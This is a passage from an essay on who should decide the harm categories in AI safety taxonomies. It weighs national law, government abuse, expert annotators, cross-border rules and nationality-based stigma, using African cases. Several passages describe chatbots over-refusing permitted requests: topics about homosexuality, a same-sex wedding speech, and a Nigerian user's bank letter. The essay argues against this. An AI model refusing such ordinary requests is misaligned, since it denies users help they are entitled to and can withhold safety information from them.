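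Law is useful evidence of harm. A statute often defines conduct more precisely than a company's policy does, and an offence shows that a legislature once took the conduct seriously. Developers also have to obey the law where they operate. But "illegal here" and "harmful" should be separate fields in a taxonomy. A model with information about Nigerian law can warn a gay user about the risk of prosecution. If the taxonomy labels homosexuality harmful, the model may refuse to discuss it and never give that warning.

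### When governments choose the categories

The most serious objection to local authority is that governments may use it against their own citizens. Segun and colleagues report that in 2022 the Nigerian government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts it considered inappropriate or anti-government. They also describe activists' fears about police facial recognition in Uganda and surveillance cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe. A government that wants to delete criticism could also classify it as a harm so that chatbots would refuse to write it.

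Existing categories, such as "subverting state authority" in AIR 2024 and separatism in IndoSafety, could cover political argument as well as violence. For example, a request to plan a bombing and a request for arguments for independence could both come under separatism, though only the first needs a safeguard.

Segun and colleagues propose an early-warning system that would flag inflammatory stories in African languages so that communities, journalists and authorities could quickly stop them from spreading. But the officials who approached Twitter could use it to find critics. The human-rights part of the plan is meant to prevent such abuse, but it relies on governments to write the legal protections. Publishing every official request to add or remove a category would be a useful extra check.

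Defenders of national authority can reply that foreign companies aren't neutral either. An executive in San Francisco who overrules an African parliament has no mandate from anyone in that country, and "human rights" can sound like another term for American preferences.

That is a good argument against giving companies the last word, but outside reviewers don't have to be Western. Spiniello places the African Union's AI strategy alongside other continental documents, including a declaration on freedom of expression and access to information. In 2014 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights condemned violence based on sexual orientation or gender identity. African reviewers could use these standards to reject a harm category that targets dissent or gay people.

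### Who speaks for the people most exposed?

Taking authority away from governments doesn't automatically give it to the people at risk. Annotators are often educated people with a good internet connection, and a linguist in Lagos may know little more than one in London about life in a fraud training house. *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (Stanford HAI, 2025) drew on interviews with 20 scholars and practitioners, who found that the term often implies that very different places are alike. A single "Global South representative" could be speaking for more than 70 countries.

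Exclusion also happens within rich countries. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of 254 papers about race, 245 described the harm in terms of ethics and only three in terms of safety. These counts partly reflect how researchers label their fields, and a paper about Hausa speakers might not have counted as naming a Black community. Even so, a developer who read only safety research would learn almost nothing about racial harm.

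Affected groups can notice harms that general systems miss. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to write guidelines for AI-generated pictures of blind people and people with dwarfism. The harms included showing blind people in blindfolds and adults with dwarfism as fantasy characters. Leading safety detectors had passed all 2,400 test images, but about 35% of them broke the guidelines.

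Pairs of experts agreed closely when they labelled a sample of 100 images. Their kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.65 for images of blind people and 0.97 for images of people with dwarfism. This shows that the experts understood the rules in much the same way, but not that the rules were right or that the experts had the authority to set them.

Suppose a government tells two annotators to label every request about same-sex relationships as harmful, and they do so without a mistake. Their kappa is 1, which means they agree perfectly. Another team's kappa on the full test set can also be 1, even if it labels all those requests harmless.

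Xu and colleagues measured agreement, and two disability advocacy organisations also reviewed and refined the guidelines. That review is better evidence of legitimacy than agreement is. The annotators were experts rather than community members, to spare the community from offensive images. This was considerate, but it gave the people depicted less control over the final labels. It is also unclear who could change the guidelines if community members disagreed with the organisations.

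Disagreement between raters may even be a good sign. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* cites research in which ratings differed systematically between demographic groups, with men, for example, rating answers as less toxic than women did. Ten people might be asked to judge a threat of spiritual harm, including two who once swore an oath under such a threat in a fraud training house. If those two call it coercion and the other eight call it folklore, a majority vote discards the only opinions based on experience. The two could still be wrong, but a developer should hear their reasons before counting votes.

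### Rules that cross borders

Same-sex marriage is legal in South Africa, while Nigerian law punishes it with up to 14 years in prison. If a Nigerian living in Johannesburg asks a chatbot for help with a speech for a same-sex wedding, there is no obvious reason for Nigeria's rule to apply. A cautious AI company might apply it anyway if it couldn't tell where the user was, or if it wanted one rule for the whole continent.

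Always applying the strictest rule would let the most restrictive government set the rules for everyone. If each of Africa's 54 countries added one ban, a user in any of them would face 54 bans, 53 of them from governments they could not vote out. A fairer default is to apply rules against conduct that clearly injures people, such as fraud, everywhere, and to apply purely local prohibitions only in the places that adopted them. When the user's location is unknown, the model can answer and mention that the law varies.

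A few rules should still apply everywhere, such as the one against giving instructions for building guns, even though some places allow people to make them. But that rule exists because someone could be injured, and that reason doesn't apply to a wedding speech.

### Stigma

A category tied to a nationality can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Fraud has damaged the reputation of Nigerians who have nothing to do with it. PayPal didn't offer accounts in Nigeria until 2014, and at first Nigerians could only send money with them, not receive it. Freelancers with foreign clients had to find other ways to get paid. Many Nigerians attributed these restrictions to their country's reputation for fraud.

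AI systems could repeat this on a larger scale by mistaking legitimate Nigerian financial messages for fraud. Nationality is a bad signal even if it correlates somewhat with crime. If five in 10,000 requests from Nigerian users were attempts at fraud, five times the rate for users generally, a filter that treated Nigerians as suspects would still be wrong about the other 9,995 requests, including some from fraud victims asking for help.

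A taxonomy of West African fraud can name the region and include local terms such as "Yahoo-Yahoo" without treating a user's nationality as evidence against them. Testers can check for bias by changing only the names and places in harmless requests. If a model helps James in Bristol write a letter to a bank but refuses the same request from Chinedu in Enugu, the safeguard discriminates.

### Ways to divide the authority

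| Arrangement | Who makes the decision | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Developer, after hearing local advisers | Adding missing examples | The developer ignores the advice |
| National control | Government | Recording what the law requires | Officials list dissent as harm |
| Regional standard | An institute or a union of states | Helping small countries bargain with companies | Slow compromises between governments |
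| Local proposal with review and appeal | Local panel and developer, subject to outside reviewers | Moving a boundary or adding a ban | Cost and delay |

For new restrictions, local proposal with outside review and a right of appeal seems the most promising, because it doesn't leave any one candidate in sole control. It could work like this:

1. A local panel proposes an entry, with evidence and harmless counterparts. Its members include people who have suffered the harm and people whom the restriction would affect.
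2. Reviewers from other countries, including neighbouring ones, ask whether the entry describes a real injury and whether it targets an opinion or an identity. They can reject it, but they can't write their own version.
3. The developer adopts the entry or publishes its reasons for refusing.
4. Anyone affected can appeal, and people who did not approve the entry hear the appeal.

An entry on oaths that keep recruits in a fraud training house would probably pass. One on "promoting homosexuality" would fail at the second step, regardless of national law. A ban on instructions for repairing Dane guns would probably pass too, but a villager who fears bandits might appeal. The villager could still lose, but would at least get an answer from someone who had considered the danger.

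Appeals already exist for social media. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, though its advice on general policy isn't binding and Meta funds the board. Appeals against a chatbot would be harder to run because a model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next, whereas a deleted post is a single event that everybody can examine. An appeal would make more sense if it challenged the written rule, using several refusals as evidence.

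A new scam may also be over before the reviewers meet. A developer could add an urgent restriction immediately and let it expire after 90 days unless the panel and reviewers approve it. Local examples of conduct that the taxonomy already forbids would need only a quick check by someone who knows the fraud and someone who knows the honest business it resembles.
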